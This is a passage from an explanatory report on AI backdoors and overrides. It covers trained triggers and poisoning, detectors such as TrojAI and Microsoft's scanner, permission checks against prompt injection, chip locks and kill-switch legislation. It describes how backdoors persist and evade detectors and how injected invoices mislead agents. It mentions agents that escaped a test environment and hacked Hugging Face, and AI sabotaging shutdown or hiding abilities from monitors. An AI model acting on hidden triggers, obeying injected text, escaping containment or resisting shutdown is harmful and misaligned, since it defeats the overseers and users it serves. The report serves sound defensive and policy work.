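Producing nonsense is easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further fine-tuning. The figure of 250 might not hold for more complicated behaviour or for models much larger than 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect.

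They also tested whether a backdoor fades. They taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They tried only three mixtures, too few to explain the differences. *Sleeper Agents* and this experiment together suggest that a trained trigger can last a long time, but its owner couldn't rely on it to keep working.

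### How the constructions score

The table compares these designs against the five requirements. The entries on revocation and auditing are mostly inferences from how each design works, because the inventors were not trying to build an official override.

| Construction | Works when called | Only the owner can call it | Survives later training | Owner can revoke it | Others can audit its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
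| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues; built by Ngo and colleagues) | Yes, in image classifiers, if the signature arrives intact | Yes, but others can resend old commands | Yes, until someone cuts it out | Only by changing the key in every copy | Yes, if someone keeps the inputs |
| Hidden backdoor in one-layer networks (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Changes a yes-or-no answer | Only until someone sees it used | Not shown | No simple way | No built-in record |
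| Hidden backdoor in deep networks (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Only makes two inputs look alike | Only until someone sees a matching pair | Only while the first layer stays fixed | No simple way | No built-in record |
| Strengthened direction (Eggen and colleagues) | 85% to 100% of altered images | No guarantee | Enough retraining removes it | By retraining | No built-in record |
| Trained trigger in a language model (*Sleeper Agents*; Souly and colleagues) | Yes, in tests | No, anyone who learns the trigger can use it | Often, but it can fade | By retraining, with no guarantee of success | Only if the inspector knows the trigger and has the inputs |

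The signature check comes closest, but only if the people running the model cooperate. A backdoor works only if its trigger reaches the model as input. A government can't send anything to a copy on a private computer with no internet connection, and anyone who has the weights and expects an override can reword or filter whatever the model reads. An AI agent that browses the web is easier to reach because the backdoor's owner could put the trigger on a web page, though the agent may never visit it.

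An override that only stops the model is simple, because the signature check can replace every answer with the same fixed message. Ordering the model to carry out a new task is much harder, because the network would have to interpret the order and act on it reliably. Trained triggers can produce more complicated behaviour of this kind, but they lack the signature's protection against use by other people.

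On a hosted service, the developer can revoke a key by installing a new public key in the one version that everyone uses, but can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. If the secret key leaked, those copies would keep accepting commands from anyone who had it, and the features that helped the override survive training would make it harder to remove.

A signature could also support an audit. If the service records its inputs, an inspector with the public key can check which secret key signed each command. But the inspector has to know the override exists, and the operator has to keep honest records. Once an authority accepts those conditions, it has little reason to hide the check in the weights. Ordinary serving software can check the same signature more efficiently, log every use and replace a key within minutes.

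## Detecting and removing backdoors

A buyer who suspects that a model contains a backdoor can search for an input that triggers it, compare its weights with those of other models, read its activations while it runs, or check the data and process that produced it. The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how, from 2020, evaluators trained collections of models, some clean and some backdoored, and competing research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the software on models the teams had never seen.

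### Searching for the trigger

A trigger search tries to reconstruct the input pattern that activates a backdoor. If a classifier sorts pictures into ten classes, the software takes each class in turn and uses gradients to design a small pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. A model is suspicious if a tiny pattern is enough for one class but not for the rest. The inspector needs the weights, some ordinary pictures and an idea of what form the trigger takes, such as a patch or a colour filter. The search can be slow. Several existing scanners needed about 50 hours for each object-detection model in TrojAI, where the limit was ten minutes, so one team designed a faster method.

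A chatbot has no short list of possible outputs, so the inspector also needs a way to recognise bad ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) defines the search as finding the text $m$ that, placed before an ordinary prompt $x$, makes the answer as harmful as possible:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \ \text{Harm}\big(\text{model}(m + x)\big)$$

A search like this could miss a backdoor that makes a model stop working or recommend a certain product, because neither output looks harmful.

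BAIT, the method that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. Suppose a model has learned to reply "Click this link for more information" after a secret phrase. It has then also learned that "this" follows "Click", "link" follows "this", and so on, and it still tends to predict these words to some extent without the secret phrase. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts. If one token leads to the same continuation with high confidence across many prompts, the model is probably backdoored. The inspector doesn't have to guess the trigger or the answer, but the method assumes that the answer is always the same.

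Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three traces of a backdoor:

- **Leaked training examples.** When the researchers prompted a backdoored model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, it often reproduced pieces of the text used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger.
- **Unusual attention.** The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
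- **Loose matching.** Part of a trigger often works too, and in some models a single token is enough.

The scanner collects leaked text, picks out recurring pieces and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the model's files, but not a clean reference model or a guess at the trigger or behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

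*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such case. The backdoor was triggered when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, so the trigger was a manner of writing rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the leak and not the complete scanner, but a scanner that starts from leaked text would have had little useful text.

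### Comparing weights

Weight comparison examines a model's weights without running the model. One TrojAI team trained a simple classifier on the full lists of weights from clean and backdoored models, much as a probe is trained on activations. The inspector needs models of the same design, labelled as clean or backdoored. Subtracting the weights of a clean reference model can help, because it leaves only what later training changed.

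The method has to allow for differences in neuron order, because reordering the neurons in a layer does not change what the network computes. Two models trained from different random starting points may therefore have similar weights in a different order. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them solves part of this problem.

TrojAI measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On networks that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

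The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger searches and for this weight classifier.

| Type of model | Trigger search (AUC) | Weight classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023, with more varied designs and data | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Agents that cross a grid with lava in fixed places, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
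| Agents that cross a grid with lava in random places, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Question-answering models | 0.92 (2021) | 0.97 (2023) |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | – |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 | – |

The weight classifier did well when the inspector had similar models to learn from, but it failed almost completely on the varied object detectors. Trigger search worked better on varied models, though it did poorly on network traffic. Reese and colleagues also found that teams tended to tune their software to one round. Backdoor detectors that did well on one set of image classifiers often did badly on the next.

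The perfect score for language models came from a narrow test. The models were all versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and evaluators included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Less reliable triggers still matter, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved problem, since a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

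Entrants in TrojAI's contests had to submit only a score, but an inspector usually wants to know what the trigger is. In a 2024 competition, the organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and kept four of them secret. Competitors tried to produce pictures of the triggers, and 100 people then tried to identify each picture from eight options. TrojAI's evaluators entered a tool called FEUD, which had the second-highest average recognition rate. People recognised its clownfish 92% of the time and its smiley face 82%, but its apple only 3% and its wood grain 5%. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the apple and wood grain pictures were misleading.

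### Reading activations

A probe can detect a backdoor as it activates. For one set of TrojAI language models, evaluators trained a probe for each planted backdoor, and at the best layer the probes had an average AUC of 0.935. The AUC was 0.998 when the planted answer always came directly after the trigger in the training data, and 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text.

These evaluators knew the triggers, but an inspector normally wouldn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a result more useful to inspectors, in which probes on models like those in *Sleeper Agents* reached an AUC above 0.99 even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. It cautions that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

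Activation reading can detect a backdoor only when the input contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention in backdoored models concentrated on the trigger only when a prompt contained it. Activation reading is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before purchase.

Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some sparse autoencoder features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the language switch. Removing other features suppressed the switch.

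### Checking the data and the process

An inspector with the complete training data can look for the examples that planted a backdoor, but this is hard if there are few of them. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, 250 poisoned documents among the equivalent of about 155 million were enough to plant one. The inspector also has to trust that the data is complete. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored language models for testing detectors, points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples and that outsiders inspecting an open-weight model usually have no training data at all. TrojAI mostly excluded data audits for a similar reason.

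With full records of the training, an inspector could repeat it and check that it produces the same weights. That would still miss a backdoor in the random numbers for the first layer, like that of Bogdanov and colleagues, unless the inspector supplied those numbers.

### What a false alarm rate means when backdoors are rare

Microsoft says its scanner has a low false-positive rate but gives no figure in its announcement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

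The difference between 0% and 21% matters a great deal in practice. Let $p$ be the share of models with a backdoor, $d$ the share of those that the scanner catches and $f$ the share of clean models that it flags. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose an online library holds 10,000 models and ten have backdoors. A scanner with a detection rate of 88% finds about nine of them.

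| False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 21% | 9 | about 2,100 | 0.4% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than nine out of ten models flagged as backdoored would be clean. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

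TrojAI's AUC figures don't determine a detector's false alarm rate, which also depends on the threshold its owner chooses. As a rough guide, if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would have to flag about 21% of clean models to catch 88% of backdoored ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, it would catch about 37% of backdoored models.

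A flag is more useful if it comes with a candidate trigger, as Microsoft's does, because the inspector can then test it. The weight classifier gives only a score. But a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a clean model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. In clean object detectors, a search can find patches that fool the model more than half the time. A search for a planted trigger often recovers only an imperfect copy that works 50% to 70% of the time, so planted and natural triggers can be hard to tell apart. An accidental weakness may still be worth repairing.

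### Why the detectors and the theorems can both be right

The undetectability theorems seem to conflict with detectors that score above 0.9, but they concern different backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem limits the total variation distance $d$ between honest and backdoored models. At any threshold, a detector's hit rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most $d$, and it follows that

$$\text{AUC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + d - \tfrac{d^2}{2}$$

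If $d$ is 0.1, no detector can achieve an AUC above about 0.6, however many clean models it has for comparison. A true AUC of 0.92 requires $d$ to be at least 0.6, so the backdoored models in most TrojAI rounds must have differed substantially from the clean ones.

The traces a backdoor leaves depend on how it was made. Most TrojAI backdoors, like those Microsoft studied, came from training on poisoned examples. This training instils a strong new behaviour, and the model may also memorise some of the examples and respond to approximate triggers. The cryptographic backdoors don't come from training on examples, so they leave no such traces, although anyone who reads the weights can find Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check. TrojAI excluded backdoors that alter a network's design, on the grounds that a buyer can compare the design with the published one.

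Neither the theorems nor the tests of detectors settle whether a backdoor in a commercial chatbot can be found. The strongest theorem doesn't cover the chatbot's design, and researchers have mostly tested detectors on backdoors triggered by fixed phrases in much smaller models. An attacker can also study the detectors before designing a backdoor. A scan that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that nobody planted a backdoor by a common method, but weak evidence that no expert designed one to evade detection. The same is true of the absence of any documented backdoor in the major Chinese models.

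### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection is unreliable, a buyer can treat every model as suspect and try to remove any backdoor it might contain. Knowing the trigger makes removal much easier. One TrojAI team reconstructed triggers in text classifiers and used them to cut the triggers' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

Without the trigger, the usual approach is retraining. A method called selective amnesia first trains a classifier on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. It then trains the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples. These restore the proper task but not the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. (It has no connection with SEAM, the self-destructing safeguard, though it has the same acronym.)

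TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the share of the backdoor removed by the share of ordinary ability kept:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the trigger works. If a method cut ASR from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity would be $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

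Results for image classifiers were good. The best method described runs a second network alongside the classifier instead of retraining it. The second network compares the classifier's activations for each picture with those for 300 reference pictures and corrects them if necessary. Triggers then worked 7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 96%. However, building the second network required 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored. In a separate comparison, using reference pictures from a different subject area raised the triggers' success rate from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 90%.

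Language models were much harder. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time in its models. The 0.52 overstates how well removal worked, because the average includes clean models, which automatically get full marks for removal. The entry that weakened the triggers most brought their success rate down to 41%, but its models scored 25% on a four-option knowledge test, the same as guessing. Newer methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a form of adversarial training on a model's activations that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

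For some tasks, correcting the outputs does provide a guarantee. Suppose a model should compute $f(x) = 3x$, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, and a backdoor makes it answer 50 instead of 21 when $x = 7$. A user who wants $f(7)$ can pick a random number $r$ from 0 to 100, ask the model about $7 + r$ and about $r$, and subtract:

$$f(7) = f(7 + r) - f(r)$$

With $r = 40$, the model outputs 40 for input 47 and 19 for input 40, and the difference is 21. The method fails only if one of the two inputs is the backdoored one, which happens for two of the 101 possible values of $r$. Taking the most common answer over several random choices of $r$ makes an error very unlikely.

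The guarantee holds even if nobody can detect the backdoor. It requires only that the model be right on most inputs, and a trigger rare enough to escape testing is also unlikely to appear in random questions. The method must ask the model at least two questions for every answer. It can also reduce accuracy, because it imposes the simple formula everywhere. If the true task differs from the formula on 5% of inputs, the corrected answers will be wrong on those inputs even if the original model was right.

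Few neural network tasks have such a formula. For example, no known rule derives the right answer to a legal question from the answers to two random ones. A chatbot's owner could reword every prompt before the model reads it, which would destroy any digital signature in the prompt. Rewording might not stop a trained trigger that tolerates variation or responds to the subject of the conversation, and it could also change what the user meant.

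## Enforcement outside the weights: permission checks, access tiers and hardware locks

A buyer who can't be sure that a model is free of backdoors can still limit what the model can do. A language model only produces text. When an AI agent sends an email or pays a bill, ordinary software finds the request in the model's output and carries it out, and that software can also block the request. A company's servers can also place fewer restrictions on some customers than on others, and a chip could block a model from running at all.

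### Rules that code can check exactly

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. The agent reads each invoice and outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a recipient and an amount in dollars. Before paying, the software checks that

$$\text{amount} \le 500$$

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to send 4,000 dollars to a stranger, and the model follows it, an attack called prompt injection. The software blocks the payment because it exceeds the 500-dollar limit. The software doesn't read the invoice, so neither the invoice's wording nor a backdoor in the model can change the result.

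The company still has to write the correct rule. An agent could make ten payments of 400 dollars, so a cap on daily spending requires a running total. The payment tool also has to be the only way for the agent to spend money. If the agent can use a browser logged in to the company's bank, it can avoid the check.

The rule "no deceptive message" is harder to enforce with software checks. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant reports that the pressure in a tank is normal. Software can check who receives the report and how long it is, but the words are the same whether the report is honest or not. An engineer could connect the software to the pressure gauge and reject any reported pressure that differs from the reading. That would exactly enforce a narrower rule, that the reported pressure must match the gauge, but the agent could still mislead people by not mentioning that the gauge is broken.

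*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports tests that ran into this limit. Two small open-weight models were given 13 tasks involving email, files and industrial settings, with malicious instructions planted in the material they read. The strictest checker allowed only actions that the user's request called for. The smaller model tried to carry out 64% of the attacks and the larger one 84%, but the checker let through only 2 of 156 and 12 of 156, respectively. All of these were false statements in a pressure report that the agent had permission to write. The real number may be higher, because the scoring counted a false report only if it used the attacker's exact phrase.

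Checks can also fail because of poor code. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 working variants of their attacks. A simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27, basic checks on the details of each call 18, more careful checks 6, and the strictest checker 1. Commercial products have such flaws too. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) cite a bug reported in March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the agent joined several commands, the software compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face that summer also escaped a test environment meant to contain them.

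### Tracking where an instruction came from

A limit on the amount doesn't show whether the user or a malicious document asked for the payment. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that labels all data as trusted (0) or untrusted (1). Anything the agent derives from two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, takes the worse label:

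$$\text{label}(z) = \max\big(\text{label}(x),\ \text{label}(y)\big)$$

Once the model has read an email from a stranger, the software gives its output the label 1 and blocks consequential actions, such as sending a message to an outside address. Other labels record who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, the agent can send a summary of both only to Bob and Carol.

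The drawback is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. To complete the tasks in a to-do list, an agent must read the list, but reading it may block the actions those tasks require. FIDES reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text in a sealed variable. The agent can pass the text on without seeing it, or ask a second model that has no tools to extract an answer in a fixed format. With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents in areas such as banking and travel. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

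The loss compared with an unprotected agent can still reach 30% on AgentDojo for defences of this kind, according to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They object that this comparison treats every blocked action as a failure, when the software could ask a person to approve it. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before most consequential actions, so a reliable check can reduce interruptions. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning, which cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. But the software then treats the email as trusted, so the user has to notice anything malicious in it.

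Human approval is weak protection by itself. If a reviewer wrongly approves one malicious request in ten, and each decision is independent, an agent that asks 25 times has about a 93% chance ($1 - 0.9^{25}$) of getting at least one request approved. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated reviewers who also get tired. With no automatic checks, a fully compromised model always carried out a severe action. Automatically refusing everything after the first request reduced this to 17% of cases. These figures depend on assumptions about reviewers, since no real people took part.

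### Security results and lost tasks

In ELBA, a design by Zhou and colleagues, the agent writes its actions as a small program, which the software checks before running. For example, an agent that compiles a bibliography can add only entries from a trusted database, because the function for adding entries accepts no other kind of data. The researchers tested ELBA under worst-case conditions by forcing part of the agent to follow the attacker's instructions.

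Other designs also place a checker between the model and its tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compares each call with formal rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulates a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly. *LivePI* (2026) tests agents that can use email accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Cost to ordinary work |
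|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest checker of Aljumaily and colleagues | 156 attacks on each of two small models | 1.3% and 7.7% | No loss of completed tasks |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo | None | Up to 30% fewer completed tasks for such designs |
| ELBA (Zhou and colleagues) | 735 forced attacks on each of four models | None | 40–48% of tasks completed under attack, compared with 67–76% without the rules |
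| *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* | Recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o | 0.79% | No loss of completed tasks |
| *Bounded Agents* | 609 inserted attacks | 18, or 3% | 8.6 percentage points fewer completed tasks |
| *LivePI* | Agents with email and wallets | None | 1 of 899 ordinary tool calls blocked |

The results that make enforcement look least burdensome also come from the least demanding tests. A recorded run can't show what an agent would try after the software blocked an action. *LivePI* used seven rules written for the risks in its test environment, but a company can't foresee every risk that precisely. In *Bounded Agents*, 4 of the 18 successful attacks worked because a rule was missing.

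Some users may not need the strict designs. When Zhou and colleagues used ordinary attacks instead of forced ones, all the models they tested resisted all 105, even with the rules switched off. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a defence that marked untrusted text and also used the model itself to detect attacks. On the larger model they tested, it stopped every attack, which was better than their strictest checker. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and Aljumaily and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to 12 recent defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The strict designs complete fewer tasks but protect against skilled attackers, so they make more sense for an agent with access to a bank account than for one that sorts photographs.

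Permission checks bind the model and anyone who manipulates it through documents or prompts. The operator writes the rules and can change them.

### Different safeguards for different customers

Access tiers let a developer offer one model with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI reserves some cyber features for approved users. The serving software looks up the account behind each request and applies that account's settings. It might run a safeguard classifier for cyberattacks on most accounts but skip it for a security company that the developer has vetted.

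A developer can give a government agency broader permissions in the same way, without a secret trigger in the weights, by recording in a database that the agency's account may, for example, analyse malware. This meets most of the requirements for an official override better than a backdoor does, and retraining the model doesn't affect the permission. However, the agency depends on the developer's servers and continued agreement.

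Skipping a classifier does not remove refusals that the developer trained into the model. For those, the developer needs a second version of the weights with different training, or a removable module such as GRAM's. A version with fewer refusals would be more valuable to a thief, so the developer would have to guard it more carefully.

Access tiers rely on identity checks at several points. The developer has to confirm the organisation's identity, the software has to confirm that each request comes from that organisation, and the organisation has to control which of its staff use the account. A front company could pass the first check with convincing documents, and someone with a stolen key could pass the second. Knowing the organisation also doesn't tell the developer who is typing. Anthropic had this problem in June 2026, when it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because it couldn't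 check users' nationality.

Developers of open-weight models can use access tiers only until they publish the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They point out that identity checks, input and output restrictions, and oversight of use all depend on the developer controlling the interface, and that publishing the weights ends this control.

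### Weights that only approved chips can open

Encryption could extend a developer's control to copies on other people's machines. The customer receives a scrambled file, and a server releases the key only to an approved chip running approved software. The chip proves this through remote attestation, which typically works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key.
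2. The developer's server sends the chip a random number, so that an old reply won't work.
3. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running, and signs the fingerprint together with the random number.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
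5. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The approved software could include the developer's safeguard classifiers, so a customer couldn't leave them out. Attestation could also help an outside inspector confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

The signing part of a hardware lock already exists. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes cryptographic attestation as a feature of modern graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. But nobody has demonstrated a complete lock for the most advanced models.

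A hardware lock also has weaknesses. A fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, and one bug could leak the weights. The customer has the machine and unlimited time, so they can try to read the protected memory or extract the signing key. With that key, they could make an ordinary computer pass as an approved chip. A single decrypted copy would defeat the lock permanently, because the developer can't encrypt a copy that someone else already has. A customer could also distil the model from its answers without breaking the lock.

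### Finding chips and switching them off

Most policy proposals for chips concern their location, because US officials believe that Chinese buyers have obtained billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips through other countries. The leading method, often called ping-based verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signed reply arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the signal has covered the distance twice, so the chip's distance $d$ in kilometres is at most

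$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause the delay. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and uses it to answer from Singapore.

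IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank study, found the method much less precise than GPS but good enough for export controls. It estimated that a software-only version would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET later compared methods and favoured ping-based checks with a few physical inspections. Inspections can cover cases that software can't, such as a chip that never connects to the internet.

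Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, has begun to use location checks. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install themselves, estimates location from data about the chip and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

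This was a company's condition of business. The Chip Security Act, the main bill to make location checks compulsory, was not yet law in early December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the original version of May 2025 would have given companies six months to add location checks to export-controlled chips and made exporters report diversion or tampering. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

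A chip's location does not show who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats checks on location, on users and on what they do with the chips as separate problems. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia could train a model there while every chip passes its location check. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that Congress should focus on buyers and their behaviour instead of location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, presents it as an advantage that the software reveals a chip's approximate region but nothing about the work it is doing.

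Remote disabling would go further. In one possible design, a chip runs only while it has a recent licence signed by some authority, and stops when the licence expires. This would work even on a disconnected machine, but the chip couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from one used by a hospital, and anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The Chip Security Act as introduced did not order remote disabling, but it directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to study further chip mechanisms and require them later if appropriate.

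None of the measures in this section binds someone who has a usable copy of the weights and their own hardware. They can build an agent without permission checks, they don't need an account, and their copy is already decrypted. A lock on Nvidia's chips wouldn't affect them if they used another company's. Export controls may still leave them with too few chips to run the largest models for many users at once, but wouldn't restrict what they use the models for.

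## Shutdown orders and control after delivery

A kill switch is any technical means of quickly stopping or restricting a running AI system. A company that offers a model through its own servers can stop it in several ways, and other companies may be able to stop it too. A copy on a customer's own machines is harder to control because the developer may have no connection to it.

### What a switch stops and who can use it

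Feldgoise and colleagues point out that kill switches are standard in industry. Refineries and chemical plants, for example, have systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. The table lists the levels at which someone can stop an AI system, with the parties that would usually be in control in the second column. The network and hardware actions come from Feldgoise and colleagues.

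| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Developer | Suspend one account | Stop the model for everyone |
| Software that connects the model to its tools | Company running the agent | Stop one agent | Block the software for all its users |
| Network | Internet or cloud provider | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
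| Hardware | Owner of the data centre | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

The right shutdown measure depends on the incident and on where the model is running. If a criminal is misusing a hosted model, the developer can close the account. An agent that has escaped from a test without its developer noticing may require several broader measures, which the parties in control have to coordinate. An agent that has broken into another company's computers may still depend on its developer's servers for every token it produces, in which case the developer can stop the agent by stopping the model on those servers. If the agent has copied the weights to another machine, stopping the model on the developer's servers doesn't affect that copy.

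Before anyone can use a shutdown switch, they have to trace the incident, choose the least disruptive measure that would end it and contact whoever controls that measure. Suppose it takes six hours to notice an attack, 12 to trace it, five to approve an order and one to shut the model down. A switch that worked in a minute would only cut the total from 24 hours to about 23.

Many organisations can't reliably stop even their own agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey in which the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

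### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the main US bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. If renting one chip cost $2 an hour, $100 million would rent 50,000 chips for about six weeks. The bill would apply only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

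The revenue condition, read literally, could exclude a new model because the model would have earned nothing in the year before its release. A model used only within a company would not be covered either. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could change both definitions, since the bill requires it to update them within 90 days and then every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

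DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
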